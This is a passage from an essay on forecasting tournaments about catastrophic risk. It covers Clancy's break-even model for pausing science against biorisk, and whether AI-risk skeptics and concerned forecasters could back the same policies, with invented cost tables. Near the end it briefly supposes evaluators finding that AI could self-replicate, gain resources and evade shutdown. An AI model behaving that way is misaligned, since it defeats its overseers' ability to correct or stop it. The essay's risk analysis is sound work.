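A simple version of his model has a parent who could pause science for one year. The pause would spare the child and the grandchild one year of extra danger. If the extra chance of death in that year is *d*, and each life is worth *U*, the pause saves 2*dU*. But new discoveries take decades to spread, and the grandchild would lose their benefits. Clancy estimates that a year of science improves a lifetime by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The gains and losses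 are equal when

2*dU* = (0.125% + 0.261%) × *U*

so *d* is about 0.19%. In his preferred full model, the break-even point is about 0.13% a year.

The XPT forecasts imply much smaller dangers. Clancy derives an extra annual chance of death of 0.0021% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the answers of at most 14 biosecurity experts. The second figure is 18 times the first, but both are well below the break-even point. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right and 48 times as much if the experts are. An official who left the risk of extinction out of the decision could therefore support science without deciding which group to believe.

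Extinction changes this, because it would also destroy whatever value the distant future holds. The superforecasters' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000, and the experts' forecasts imply about 1 in 4,375. Clancy calculates how valuable the future would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile. He measures that value in years of life for today's population at today's level of wellbeing, and counts only the period after the world has changed too much for past trends to be a guide.

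| Whose forecasts | Preferred model | Simpler model of health |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 18,967 years | 90,964 years |
| Biosecurity experts | 95 years | 472 years |

Someone who values that future at 1,000 such years should support faster science if they use the superforecasters' forecasts and oppose it if they use the experts'. So for a wide range of reasonable views about the future, the decision depends on which group's forecasts they use.

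Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. He cites evidence from the XPT that people who predicted others' forecasts well were less worried. He also cites an older exercise in which futurists and biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. He notes that the XPT participants most worried about AI were also more worried about natural catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance of one, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. He suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. That is plausible, but one attack is little evidence, and FRI later found no link between short-run accuracy and lower forecasts of risk.

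He gives the superforecasters more weight, but if we average the two extinction risks using his weights, about 98% of the result still comes from the experts' figure. That average lowers the break-even value of the future in his preferred model from about 19,000 years to roughly 500. An official can therefore think the experts are probably wrong and still make a decision that depends mostly on their forecast.

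Clancy lowers his estimate of the danger further by arguing that the necessary discoveries may already exist, or that faster science might produce defences sooner. He gives each an even chance, which leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He accepts that large enough losses in that 6% could outweigh the gains, but is reluctant to base the decision on a model so far from historical experience. He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, as many governments try to encourage both economic growth and renewable energy. This avoids much of the dispute, except for research that is itself unusually dangerous, such as making viruses more infectious.

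### Can the two sides support the same policy?

Some of the 2023 skeptics thought their disagreement with the concerned group should make no difference to policy. One, quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues, said governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". The skeptics' own median for an event of that kind was 1%. Another skeptic described the risk as low at first glance but far too high given the stakes. However, these remarks come from only a few people, and believing the risk is too high doesn't commit anyone to a particular measure.

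An invented example shows when such agreement would last. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth. An official counts only the eight billion people now alive and values each life at $1 million, so that a catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. The most the policy is worth depends on the probability:

| Forecast used | Chance of catastrophe | Most the policy is worth |
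|---|---|---|
| Skeptical median | 0.12% | $960 billion |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | $14 trillion |
| Average | 10% | $80 trillion |
| Concerned median | 20% | $160 trillion |

On these assumptions, both sides should support a $10 billion programme of safety tests. They should disagree about slowing AI development at a cost of $5 trillion, which would be well worth the money on the concerned group's forecasts but not on the skeptics'. They could disagree even about cheaper measures if the skeptics doubted that those measures would reduce the risk at all.

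Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because the stakes are so large that even a poorly supported 1% can justify drastic measures. Their objection is strongest when people also count all the lives that might ever exist, since almost any probability above zero would then justify such measures. The table leaves out future lives, but its $960 billion figure still depends on the skeptics' guess of 0.12%. Such a table is safer for comparing policies than for setting a budget.

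Timing may matter as much as cost. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took the skeptics' concern about later centuries to mean that both sides would favour many of the same precautions, but that skeptics would see them as less urgent. That seems right for research and institutions that take decades to build, but it gives less support to emergency measures now, which many skeptics could reasonably want to postpone.

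### What waiting would buy

Officials who postpone a decision until the forecasters agree will probably wait a long time. The answer to the best single question in the 2023 study was expected to remove only about 5% of a typical pair's disagreement by 2030. More debate looks no more promising, since Karger says there is no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours on the subject instead of 50 to 100.

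Forecasters could also come to agree without learning more about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the XPT's published medians may anchor forecasts in later tournaments, especially if organisers pay people to predict one another's answers. An official who had waited for that consensus would have no better grounds for acting than before.

The 5% figure applies to one question at a time, and several events together could teach people more. Suppose three separate events each triple everyone's odds. The skeptics would go from 0.12% to about 3%, and the concerned group from 20% to 87%. The gap in percentage points would be far larger, but both sides would value the invented policy at more than $5 trillion, so they would agree on what to do. The skeptics can't expect this, though, because under the averaging rule they can give at most about a one in 26 chance of seeing evidence that would raise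 their forecast to 3%.

For that policy, the official only needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.625%, the level at which cutting it by a tenth is worth $5 trillion. A single event could settle this. If an evaluator found that AI could replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown, the median skeptic's forecast would be 1%, which is above the threshold, and both sides would support the policy.

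Waiting for that finding could be sensible if the policy is expensive and hard to reverse, and if there would still be time to act afterwards. Most of the skeptics expect there would be, but many in the concerned group doubt it. The official can't avoid that disagreement by waiting, but can adopt the cheap measures now and decide in advance which findings would justify the expensive ones.
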